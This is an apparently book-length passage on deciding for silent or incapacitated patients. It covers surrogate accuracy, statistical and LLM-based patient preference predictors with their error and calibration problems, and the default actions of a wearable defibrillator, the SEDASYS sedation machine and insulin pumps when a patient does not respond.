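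The resident may be holding out her arm because she wants to live, or because she is used to doing so for nurses. A robot has no good way to tell, and following her written refusal could be irreversible. It should alert a doctor at once and show the doctor both the document and what the resident is doing. If the doctor asks a court to decide, the Act allows the doctor to give life-sustaining treatment in the meantime.

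## Predicting what a silent patient would have chosen

A surrogate who has to use substituted judgement may have only a few hours to decide and no record of what the patient wanted. Some researchers think a computer could predict the patient's choice more accurately than a surrogate can. Judging that claim requires knowing how accurate surrogates are without help.

### How often surrogates are right

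Researchers can't check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so they describe a hypothetical illness to a person who still has capacity and ask which treatments she would want. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

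*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the same team's 2006 systematic review of 16 such studies. The review covered 151 scenarios, nearly all about life-sustaining treatment, and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that their accuracy was 79% when the question concerned the patient's current health but 58% when it concerned dementia, a common reason for needing a surrogate.

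Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate at predicting the patient's wishes than relatives the law would have picked, and talking about treatment beforehand made no measurable difference. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, suggests that such talks only make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate than surrogates.

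People may be projecting their own wishes onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (*On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, 2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners. The participants expected their partners' choices to be much like their own.

An accuracy figure such as 68% means little unless we also know how many patients chose each option. If 80 out of 100 patients want a treatment, someone who always guesses yes will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients.

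Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule almost as crude as this. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she does not want it otherwise. They derived the rule from surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to live on in a coma with no chance of recovery. In the scenarios the rule covered, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that these scenarios were easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

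The rule takes account of the prognosis but nothing else about the patient, so matching its accuracy is a poor result for surrogates who had known the patient for decades. But the surrogates and the rule may have been right about different patients. A wife may be the only one who knows that her husband, unlike most people, would want treatment even in a coma.

### The patient preference predictor

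In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a March 2026 paper, describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, health, values, experience of illness and other characteristics, and ask which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would relate these characteristics to their choices. When a patient lost capacity, a clinician would enter her details and get a probability that she would want the treatment.

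Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, is one way to calculate it. Suppose 65% of married people in their sixties want resuscitation, which is odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86. If the survey shows that being over 85 halves the odds and being widowed multiplies them by 0.8, a widow of 88 has odds of 1.86 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.74. That is a probability of about 43%. (These numbers are invented.)

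The predictor was meant to help the surrogate in most cases. A daughter who is unsure what her mother would have wanted might find it useful to learn that 90% of people like her mother would refuse the treatment. She could still conclude that her mother would accept it, because she knows her mother is stubborn and has beaten the odds twice.

### A model trained on one person

Critics replied that the mother is entitled to a decision that reflects her own values, not the opinions of other 88-year-old widows. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to meet this objection in 2024 by proposing a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The paper opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she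 would want tube feeding to continue.

The personalised predictor would be an existing large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on one person's e-mails, blog posts, health records, and questionnaires and interviews about her values. Doctors or relatives could then describe the situation to the model and ask what she would have wanted. Ideally she would have agreed to this use of her data while she had capacity. If not, a surrogate might consent for her, or the developers might use only what she had published. The model could run on a hospital's own computers, so that her e-mails need not leave the hospital.

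Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, argue that the model should predict which treatment fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led her to choose otherwise. If she always refused injections because needles terrified her, they would not want the model to refuse an intravenous drug on her behalf. This aim is defensible, but it makes the model much harder to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with a person's actual choice, whereas they have no list of correct answers about that person's deeper values.

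### How well the predictions work

Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, built the first working predictor with their colleagues. They had called it overly optimistic to expect a personalised model to overcome its technical problems soon, and they used other machine-learning methods for their own. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the predictor, which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. The participants had said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

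Starke and colleagues trained three models. One used only demographic data, one used information a hospital would probably have in its records, and one added details of the person's values and preferences. They split the participants into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. The best average accuracy was 70.6%. All three models did better than the participants' partners, who scored around 58%, according to the podcast Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*.

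This looks less impressive when compared with always guessing that the patient wants CPR. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, a study from the same Swiss survey, found that 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR, so that guess would have been right about 65% of the time. That is better than the partners and only five or six points worse than the best model. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have included exactly the same people. The partners' score also depends on how one counts their many "I don't know" answers, which are less dangerous than confident wrong ones.

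The podcast also reports that demographic details such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and values. If this is correct, it is a problem for the personalised approach, whose appeal is that it relies on what makes a patient different from others of her age and sex.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions by choosing between two treatments, which varied in expected survival, side effects on daily life and out-of-pocket cost. The researchers gave GPT-4 the answers to 28 questions, and it predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with only five sample answers, barely better than chance,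 and 64% with ten. Adding more examples after that helped little. GPT-4 was most accurate when the two treatments differed most obviously.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group notes that the figure of about 70% came from patients with similar preferences. They say it is unclear whether a language model can predict the choices of patients whose preferences differ, which is the purpose of a personalised predictor.

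*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models can predict a patient's choices. It tested whether they could predict whom individual people would choose to receive a donated kidney. Showing a model 20 of a person's earlier choices improved its predictions little or not at all. But a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the rest correctly, or 76% if people could also decline to choose. The choices therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. They saw the examples only in their prompts, so fine-tuning might have worked better.

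The highest agreement comes from the smallest test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to decide about CPR for them. Across five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, the participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions. In the scenarios at either extreme, an agent could do well by guessing what most people want. The study also had no human proxy for comparison.

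Earp and colleagues place more hope in a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI simulation of each person. The simulations matched their subjects' survey answers 85% as well as the subjects matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that about 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. However, the study's 85% is relative to how consistent people are. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a simulation that does 85% as well agrees with them 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the time, which is the same as the surrogates' accuracy.

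No hospital had deployed such a system by October 2025, according to experts interviewed for Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* The researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was taking the first steps towards a pilot at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal.

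### What an accuracy figure can hide

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients would want CPR and 200 would not. The table compares three invented predictors.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Patients who would refuse CPR but get it | Patients who would want CPR but don't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always predicts yes | 80% | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 800 |
| B: seldom predicts no | 84% | 140 of 200 (70%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
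| C: predicts no more readily | 84% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Predictor A is 80% accurate but wrong about every patient who would refuse. B and C have the same accuracy, so a hospital that knew only that figure could not tell them apart. But B is wrong about most patients who would refuse, while C would let 100 more people die who wanted doctors to try to save them.

Whether B or C is better depends on how bad each error is. Suppose withholding CPR from someone who wants it is k times as bad as giving it to someone who does not. B's errors then add up to 140 + 20k and C's to 40 + 120k, so B is better if k is above 1 and C if it is below 1. Most doctors would presumably set k well above 1, because death is final and they can withdraw treatment later. But a patient who dreads surviving with severe brain damage more than dying might set it below 1.

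The same number, k, determines how likely a patient must be to want CPR before giving it is the better choice. If p is the probability that the patient wants CPR, giving it has an expected harm of 1 − p and withholding it has an expected harm of p × k. Giving it is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(1 + k), which is 20% when k = 4 and 75% when k = 1/3.

These thresholds work only if the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that about 25% of the patients to whom it assigns a 25% probability of wanting CPR do want it. If the true share is 15%, then with k = 4 the rule wrongly recommends CPR for these patients. A model can be 70% accurate and still badly calibrated, so developers need to publish both its accuracy and its calibration, along with the two error rates for each group of patients.

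### Training data that mislead the model

Error rates by group matter because groups differ in what they choose and in how doctors have treated them. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. This gap comes partly from cultural differences and partly from historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on the orders would learn the effects of both and tend to predict that a Black patient wants CPR. If the patient doesn't want it, she is in the same position as the 200 patients in the table.

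Records are also a poor guide to what patients wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences in 30.2% of cases. A model that predicted such orders perfectly could still be wrong about what most of the patients wanted.

Asking people directly avoids this problem, but their answers may depend on mistaken beliefs about the odds. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after CPR outside a hospital, and people who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A predictor trained on their answers would reproduce choices that some of them might have changed after a short talk with a doctor. Surrogates who predict a patient's stated wishes have the same problem, though they can ask the doctor about the odds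 and consider how the patient would have reacted to them.

### The patient's own reasons

Even an unbiased predictor might fail to respect the patient if it predicts her choice correctly for reasons unrelated to her. Starke and Jox argue that respecting her autonomy requires understanding how she reasoned, which takes experience of her life and relationships. They also fear that a fine-tuned model could revert to the most common view in its original training data when the patient held the opposite view.

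Earp and colleagues answer that a family who want to respect a patient's wishes are better off knowing what he wanted, even if they don't know why. A language model can also cite evidence, such as a 1990 e-mail in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. Relatives can check whether the e-mail exists and whether he was just upset that day.

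That reply is good, but it exposes the personalised predictor (Earp's "P4") to another objection, which the May 2026 paper *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises. If the man's e-mails contain clear evidence of his wishes, a search program could find it and his family could read it without a simulation of his mind. Without such evidence, the simulation has little information about him in particular to work from. The case for a simulation is strongest when the e-mails contain hundreds of small hints that together indicate his wishes, but that no relative would have the time or the memory to piece together. Tests so far have not shown that language models can do this.

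### Preferences that change with illness

A patient may adapt to an illness she once thought unbearable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a June 2026 paper, cites a systematic review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even a perfect record of what patients said last year would then be wrong about what roughly three in ten of them want now. The models that scored about 70% were tested against answers from the same survey or set of questions, so they would probably do worse at predicting what people want once they are ill.

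Defenders reply that the same limit applies to surrogates and advance directives. Earp and colleagues add that a personalised model could include data from the patient's last weeks, when her surrogate may not have been in touch with her and her directive may have been years old. This is an advantage for someone who declines slowly and keeps writing, but not for a healthy person who suddenly has a severe brain injury. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which uses neuro-intensive care as its example, criticises existing models for leaving out the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. In such a unit, the family may have to decide before anyone knows how well the patient could recover.

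### Families and the number

Grieving relatives may find a predicted percentage hard to resist. Some critics worry that they will take it as the answer, or that those who disagree will feel they have to prove the computer wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional, offer families counselling and keep people responsible for the decision. They also point out that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons when they disagree about treatment. They think disagreeing with the prediction could even help, by prompting a son, for example, to ask himself whether he is following his mother's wishes or his own.

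Making the prediction optional is a weak protection once a family has seen it, because they can't forget it. Hospitals could instead ask each relative for their own view and reasons, and write these down, before showing the prediction. This would also keep the relatives' evidence independent of the computer's.

Relatives are fairly open to the idea. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests, so they had no use for a prediction of her choice. The surrogates tended to think they should determine how treatment decisions are made, and some feared hospitals would use the predictor to deny expensive care. For some families, relying partly on a computer for the decision might ease the guilt many surrogates feel.

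The philosopher Heidi Mertes asks why anyone should predict patients' choices when doctors can ask people to write advance directives, a simpler tool that she thinks would do the job. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have had limited success and that, according to one summary of the research, advance care planning has not made end-of-life treatment match patients' goals any better. Their view of the campaigns is somewhat too pessimistic. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, across 11 randomised trials, programmes to promote directives quadrupled the odds of writing one, though with wide uncertainty, and that programmes with several sessions of spoken information did best.

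### Evidence for a person or permission for a machine

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues described two ways to use a prediction of what a patient would have chosen. A surrogate could consider it alongside other evidence and make the final decision. More radically, clinicians could follow the prediction in place of a surrogate. People could also choose between the two in their advance directives. Shalowitz and colleagues did not favor either use, because that would require deciding whether the decision itself matters more than who makes it.

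Later defenders have been more cautious. Earp and colleagues support only the first use, with people remaining responsible for treatment, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also treats a prediction as one part of the decision. Some participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops imagined the agent as their proxy, but with a human signing off. Even under the radical option of 2007, which replaces the surrogate, a clinician still carries out the treatment. None of these proposals would let a robot or a pump treat a silent patient on the basis of a model's prediction that she would agree.

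Suppose a predictor gives a 70% chance that a patient would want a drug, but her daughter, who is right 68% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, says she would not. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the patient would want it is (0.70 × 0.32) / (0.70 × 0.32 + 0.30 × 0.68), or about 52%. A pump programmed to act on anything above 50% would start the drug, while a doctor who saw that the evidence was evenly balanced could wait, phone the patient's brother or look for another note.

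A predictor would be of little use for the nursing-home resident, even as evidence. The surveys cover resuscitation and ventilators, and hardly anyone has collected data on which patients want a robot to turn them at night. Her past answers to the robot are better evidence and can help a nurse work out what she would probably say tonight.

Prediction may be most useful before a patient falls silent. The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style suggest using a personalised model to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. The patient could cross out what is wrong and sign the rest. The signed version would then be her own instruction. People often leave pre-filled answers as they are, so a nurse should read the draft through with her and ask about the entries she hasn't changed.

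## What a treatment device does when no answer comes

Even a signed directive is of little use to a device that has less than a minute to act. Such a device needs a default action for when the patient doesn't answer, and its designers have to choose it before they know anything about her. Two devices that prompt the patient for a response have had opposite defaults. A wearable defibrillator shocks a patient who doesn't answer, while SEDASYS, a machine that sedated people for bowel and stomach examinations, blocked any increase in her dose.

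### A shock unless the patient objects

Doctors prescribe a wearable defibrillator to people who may develop a deadly heart rhythm but cannot yet have an implant, for example in the first weeks after a heart attack. In the worst of these rhythms the heart quivers instead of pumping. The person faints within seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock restores the normal beat. The LifeVest, made by Zoll, works roughly like this:

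1. Electrodes against the skin record the heartbeat, and software looks for a dangerous rhythm.
2. The vest vibrates and then sounds an alarm that gets louder.
3. If the patient is awake, she can press and hold two buttons to stop the shock.
4. If she doesn't press them, or lets go while the rhythm continues, a recorded voice warns bystanders not to touch her, and the vest releases gel under the electrodes.
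5. The vest gives the shock, usually within a minute of detecting the rhythm.

The patient has to keep holding the buttons to pause the sequence. If she faints, her hands relax and the sequence continues.

Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) ran VEST, the main trial of the device, with 2,302 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack (*Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*). All received standard treatment, and two thirds also received the vest. After 90 days, 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the others had died suddenly or from a rhythm disturbance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deaths from all causes were 3.1% and 4.9%, but this difference is no longer significant after most corrections for the number of comparisons.

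The vest could help people only while they wore it. Half the group wore it for 18 hours a day or less, and only 12 of the 48 people who died were wearing it when they died. All 20 people who received a shock for a dangerous rhythm returned to a normal one, and 14 of them were alive at 90 days. The shocks therefore worked, but the trial did not establish that prescribing the vest prevents these deaths.

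Of the 29 people who received a shock, nine received one they did not need. But the vests sounded 57,451 alarms, half of which lasted seven seconds or less. A vest that gave a shock at the first sign of trouble would have hurt people unnecessarily thousands of times.

The alarms themselves are a burden, since almost one in ten people in the vest group had more than 100 in three months. In an editorial quoted by Cardiovascular Business, Field and Page advised doctors to discuss the alarms and the risk of a wrong shock with patients before prescribing the vest.

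A patient may also press the buttons to stop a shock she needs, because some people stay awake for a while in a dangerous rhythm. Pressing them shows that she is conscious and can use her hands, but it is weaker evidence about her heart. Of the sixty-nine people who used the buttons to stop a shock, three needed one within the next few minutes, received it and died anyway. Nobody can tell whether an earlier shock would have saved them.

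### No more sedative without an answer

SEDASYS gave propofol, a drug that makes people drowsy at a low dose and can stop their breathing at a higher one. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked:

1. A clinician entered a dose rate. The software calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate, which had an upper limit.
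2. During the procedure, the patient heard a request to respond and felt a handset vibrate in her hand. She answered by pressing a button on it.
3. The screen showed the staff how long she took to respond.
4. If she did not respond, the software limited increases in the infusion rate. Even when she did, it allowed no second increase for three minutes.
5. If her blood oxygen or breathing began to worsen, the software paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If they became dangerous, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

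When the patient did not respond, the machine would not raise the propofol rate, but it stopped the drug only if it also detected signs of trouble in her lungs or blood. This is sensible, because a drowsy patient who ignores a handset may be exactly as sedated as her doctor wants. Her silence still served as an early warning, and Doufas, Bakhshandeh and colleagues (2001) had tested this kind of prompt with propofol for that purpose in *Automated responsiveness test (ART) predicts loss of consciousness and adverse physiologic responses*.

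Clinicians could get around the restriction by pressing a button to give a small extra dose when the patient was in discomfort. The machine blocked the button only if less than 90 seconds had passed since the last extra dose. The button worked even if the patient was unresponsive or had stopped breathing, though the machine displayed a warning if breathing had stopped. Clinicians used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies, and the extra doses made up 27% of the propofol those patients received.

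The main trial compared SEDASYS with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients at eight centres. Each patient received a single score for how far, how long and how often their oxygen level fell. For colonoscopy, the average score was 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with the usual drugs. For examinations of the upper gut, the difference was too small to be reliable. However, 12 of the 496 SEDASYS patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the other 504. These numbers are small, and they don't show whether the extra doses were the cause. Still, because staff can easily bypass the limit, it protects a patient who doesn't respond less than its description suggests.

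Some alert patients cannot answer a handset because they are deaf, have severe arthritis or have lost a hand. SEDASYS had a mode for them in which a clinician judged whether the patient was responsive and answered the prompt on the patient's behalf. At first, staff apparently had to choose this mode before treatment began. beudamed's *P080009 S011*, a copy of an FDA record, shows that in February 2016 the agency approved a change that let staff switch to it after treatment had begun. Staff could then correct the device if it had wrongly treated a patient's silence as unresponsiveness.

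Johnson & Johnson, which owned SEDASYS, announced a month later that it would stop selling the machine because of poor sales. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* had put the potential market at 15 million procedures a year in the United States. But anaesthetists' groups objected to the machine on safety grounds, and the FDA rejected it in 2010. The agency approved it three years later on the condition that a trained anaesthesia provider be immediately available, which probably removed much of the saving that would have led hospitals to buy it. SEDASYS was also limited to light and moderate sedation, while many doctors and patients prefer deeper sedation. We can therefore learn little from its failure about whether its default when no answer came was right.

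### A threshold for acting on silence

A patient who doesn't respond to either device may be losing consciousness. With the defibrillator, this is a sign of the condition the shock treats, while with SEDASYS it is a sign that more of the drug could be dangerous. The harm that a wrong design choice could cause also differed greatly between the two devices.

Let p be the probability that the patient needs the treatment, given everything the device has measured, including her silence. The comparison of expected harms is the same as for a predicted wish to be resuscitated. The device should act on silence when

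p × harm of withholding > (1 − p) × harm of treating wrongly.

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p > harm of treating wrongly / (harm of treating wrongly + harm of withholding)

The table applies this rule to the two devices with invented harms.

| | Wearable defibrillator | SEDASYS |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in question | A shock | A higher dose |
| Harm of withholding it when needed | 100 (she dies) | 1 (she is uncomfortable) |
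| Harm of giving it when not needed | 1 (a painful shock) | 50 (she may stop breathing) |
| Threshold for p | 1/101, about 1% | 50/51, about 98% |

The designers would choose the same defaults even if some of the table's figures were off by a factor of five. If a needless shock were five times as bad as the table assumes, the threshold for the defibrillator would rise only to about 5%. If too much propofol were only a fifth as bad as assumed, the threshold for SEDASYS would fall to about 91%.

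Silence also changes p. Suppose that 2% of the alarms that last more than a few seconds come from a deadly rhythm, that nobody in such a rhythm can press the buttons, and that 5% of patients with a false alarm fail to press them because they are asleep or confused. Silence then raises the probability of a deadly rhythm from 2% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%. With SEDASYS, silence lowers the probability that the patient needs more of the drug, because a patient who is too lightly sedated is usually awake enough to answer.

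If the defibrillator vest's threshold is 1% and an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, the rule calls for a shock before the patient has had any chance to answer. The rule compares treating her now with never treating her, and leaves out the option of waiting.

Suppose that a ten-second delay does 1.5 points of harm if the rhythm is deadly, because the shock is then less likely to save her, and that half of false alarms end in that time. If p is the probability that the rhythm is deadly, waiting does an expected harm of 1.5p and prevents an expected harm of 0.5 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 25%, so the vest should wait while p is 2% and give the shock once her lack of response has raised p to 29%. The true figures are different, but this reasoning supports a short warning followed by a shock.

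Waiting is more valuable when the action is hard to undo. A doctor can give a withheld dose of propofol a minute later, but a dose already given has to wear off. SEDASYS's three-minute gap between increases gave each one time to take effect. A shock can't be undone either, but its pain passes, whereas a missed shock can kill the patient, so the vest's wait has to be short.

The resident who has to be turned at three in the morning fits neither pattern well. Her skin can usually tolerate another half hour, so a robot that gets no answer should hold off turning her and fetch someone. If nobody comes, the harm of leaving her in one position keeps growing, and waiting may be the wrong default by seven. The decision would still be the nurse's, because the rule is a way to weigh harms and does not give the robot permission to touch her.

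### Fallback in closed-loop devices

The defibrillator and SEDASYS make fairly isolated decisions. An insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor makes one every few minutes, day and night, usually for a person who isn't paying attention to it. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. Too much insulin lowers their blood sugar until they become confused, have a seizure or, rarely, die. Too little causes ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can also kill them. Stopping the pump and leaving it running are both dangerous, but the harm develops over different lengths of time.

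| What happens | Usual default | Danger if the default is wrong or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|
| The pump loses the sensor's signal | It returns to a rate of insulin that the user and her doctor programmed earlier | That rate may be too high or too low tonight |
| Software predicts low blood sugar | It reduces or stops insulin without asking | Blood sugar rises if the prediction was wrong |
| Blood sugar is already low and the user ignores the alarm | It stops insulin for a limited time | Ketoacidosis if the stop goes on for many hours |
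| The user does not confirm a dose for a meal | It does not give that dose | High blood sugar if she has eaten |

The third of these defaults has the best evidence on what happens when the user does not respond. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports a three-month trial of it, ASPIRE In-Home, in 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had previously had low blood sugar at night. When the sensor reading reached a low limit, the pump sounded an alarm. If the user did not respond, the pump stopped insulin for up to two hours and then restarted it.

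Participants whose pumps had this feature had about 32% fewer episodes of low blood sugar at night, 1.5 a week instead of 2.2. A measure combining the depth and length of the episodes was 37.5% lower. Four people had a severe episode, all in the group without the feature.

The trial also tested for the opposite harm. Pumps stopped for the full two hours on 1,438 occasions at night, and the average sensor reading afterwards was about 93 mg/dL, which is normal. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, and average blood sugar over the three months was no worse than in the other group. These results support a two-hour stop, but not one that lasts until the user wakes up and presses a button.

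The threshold rule explains why the pump starts again by itself. Let p now be the probability that the user needs insulin. Just after a low reading it might be 30%. If two hours without insulin has a harm of 2 and giving insulin to someone with low blood sugar has a harm of 20, stopping is clearly better, because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 is far below 0.7 × 20 = 14. Several hours later her blood sugar has probably recovered, so p might be 95%, and the harm of going on without insulin might be 60. The comparison is then 57 against 1, and the pump should run. She has been silent the whole time. (These figures are invented too.)

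The right default also depends on the patient's disease. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin, so an interruption in delivery tends to be less dangerous for them. This matters more as automated pumps spread beyond type 1. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, tested an automated pump in a trial of 319 adults who already used insulin. Over 13 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, fell by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and 0.3 without it. Users lose some of that benefit whenever the pump falls back to a fixed rate, which is a reason to resume automatic control quickly once the sensor works again.

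FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) provides the general US advice on fallback modes for closed-loop devices such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Its non-binding recommendations refer manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for these devices that has a clause on fallback modes.

If a sensor comes loose from a patient who is receiving a drug, FDA suggests that the device could continue at a predetermined dose while it notifies the user. The notification should explain why the mode changed, how much of the drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. The device must not interfere with a person who takes over. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given during the interruption, or it might repeat a dose. The agency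 also recommends logging every mode change.

Continuing at a preset dose suits some treatments better than others. If an anaesthesia machine loses the signal that tells it how deeply a patient is asleep, stopping the drug could let the patient wake up during surgery. A steady dose for a few minutes is safer, and an anaesthetist is in the room to take over. The case for continuing is even stronger for a ventilator that loses its oxygen sensor, since a patient who cannot breathe unaided needs the next breath within seconds. FDA's example of a limit that should hold in any mode is that a machine mixing oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, its share of ordinary air.

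Fallback modes that rely on a person are only as safe as that person's response. Under the guidance, manufacturers should allow for how long users take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and should check that users can do what the mode requires. A designer still has to decide what happens if the user never reacts, for example by setting a time limit like the insulin pump's two hours.

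The FDA warns that a closed-loop device may keep a measurement steady by giving more and more treatment, so the usual alarm doesn't sound as the patient gets worse. For example, if a patient is bleeding and the device keeps increasing the dose of a drug to maintain blood pressure, the pressure looks normal until the dose reaches its maximum. By then, the staff have lost time they could have used to find the bleeding. The alarm should therefore depend on the drug dose as well as the blood pressure.

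### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Engineers might call all these choices harm-minimising defaults, which suggests that a designer can add up the harms of each option and choose the smaller total, as the threshold rule does. But that rule gives a harm the same weight whether the device caused it or failed to prevent it, while medical ethics traditionally weighs the two differently.

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) examine what it would mean for a healthcare robot to follow the principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". They take the principle to put more weight on not causing harm than on preventing it. For example, a doctor may not kill one patient to save five, although that would reduce the total harm. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come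 to harm. Hutler and colleagues object that this combines two duties that medicine keeps separate.

A designer could include the distinction in the threshold rule by multiplying the harm of treating wrongly by a weight. With a weight of 5, the defibrillator's threshold rises from about 1% to 5%, and the vest still gives the shock. The weight matters more when the harms are similar. If withholding a needed treatment has a harm of 10 and giving it unnecessarily has a harm of 8, the threshold is 44%, and a weight of 3 raises it to 71%. A patient with a 60% chance of needing the treatment would then get it without the weight but not with it, even though the evidence about her condition is the same.

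Hutler and colleagues explain why a cautious machine should not always do nothing when it is unsure. Once a robot has started or taken on a task, failing to finish it can cause harm. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows. A robot therefore has what they call a sphere of responsibility, which depends on its task and its abilities. An elder-care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it detects one.

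An insulin pump replaces its user's own injections, so a pump that stops all night harms her more directly than a stranger who walks past without offering insulin. Likewise, if the nursing home stopped sending a nurse to turn residents once the robot arrived, a bedsore from missed turns is partly the result of bringing in the robot. The designer therefore cannot assume that a resident is safe just because the robot did not move.

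Taken too far, this argument would make every omission in an assigned task a way of causing harm. The distinction would then disappear, and a robot assigned to turn residents would have a reason to turn one who had refused. The task has to include its limits. Neither the nurse's job nor the robot's is to turn residents regardless of what they say. Hutler and colleagues add that a robot may have no responsibility for harm that a competent adult risks by her own choice, because people need to make such decisions for themselves. They also doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous. When a harm falls within its responsibility, the robot must either avoid it or hand the decision to a person.

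The defibrillator cannot hand over the decision because no one could arrive in time, so its designers had to decide beforehand what it would do. In effect, they applied the same presumption as the emergency exception, that a stranger would want to be saved.

### Patients who would have refused

That presumption is a judgement about what people value. The figure of 100 for the harm of a missed shock applies only if the patient wants to go on living. For someone with weeks to live who hopes to die quickly, withholding a shock may do no harm. If so, the threshold is 100% and the device should never give a shock. But this patient's heart rhythm may be identical to that of a patient who wants every possible treatment.

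A default treats patients who would want a shock the same as those who would not. Suppose 100 patients develop a deadly rhythm and cannot answer, and 90 of them would want a shock. If an unwanted death counts as 100 units of harm and an unwanted rescue as 30, shocking everyone causes 10 × 30 = 300 units, while shocking no one causes 90 × 100 = 9,000. Now suppose the 100 patients are in a hospice and only 20 would want a shock. Shocking everyone causes 80 × 30 = 2,400 units, and shocking no one causes 20 × 100 = 2,000. Withholding the shock is now the better default, but either default still badly wrongs some patients. Asking each patient beforehand can prevent this.

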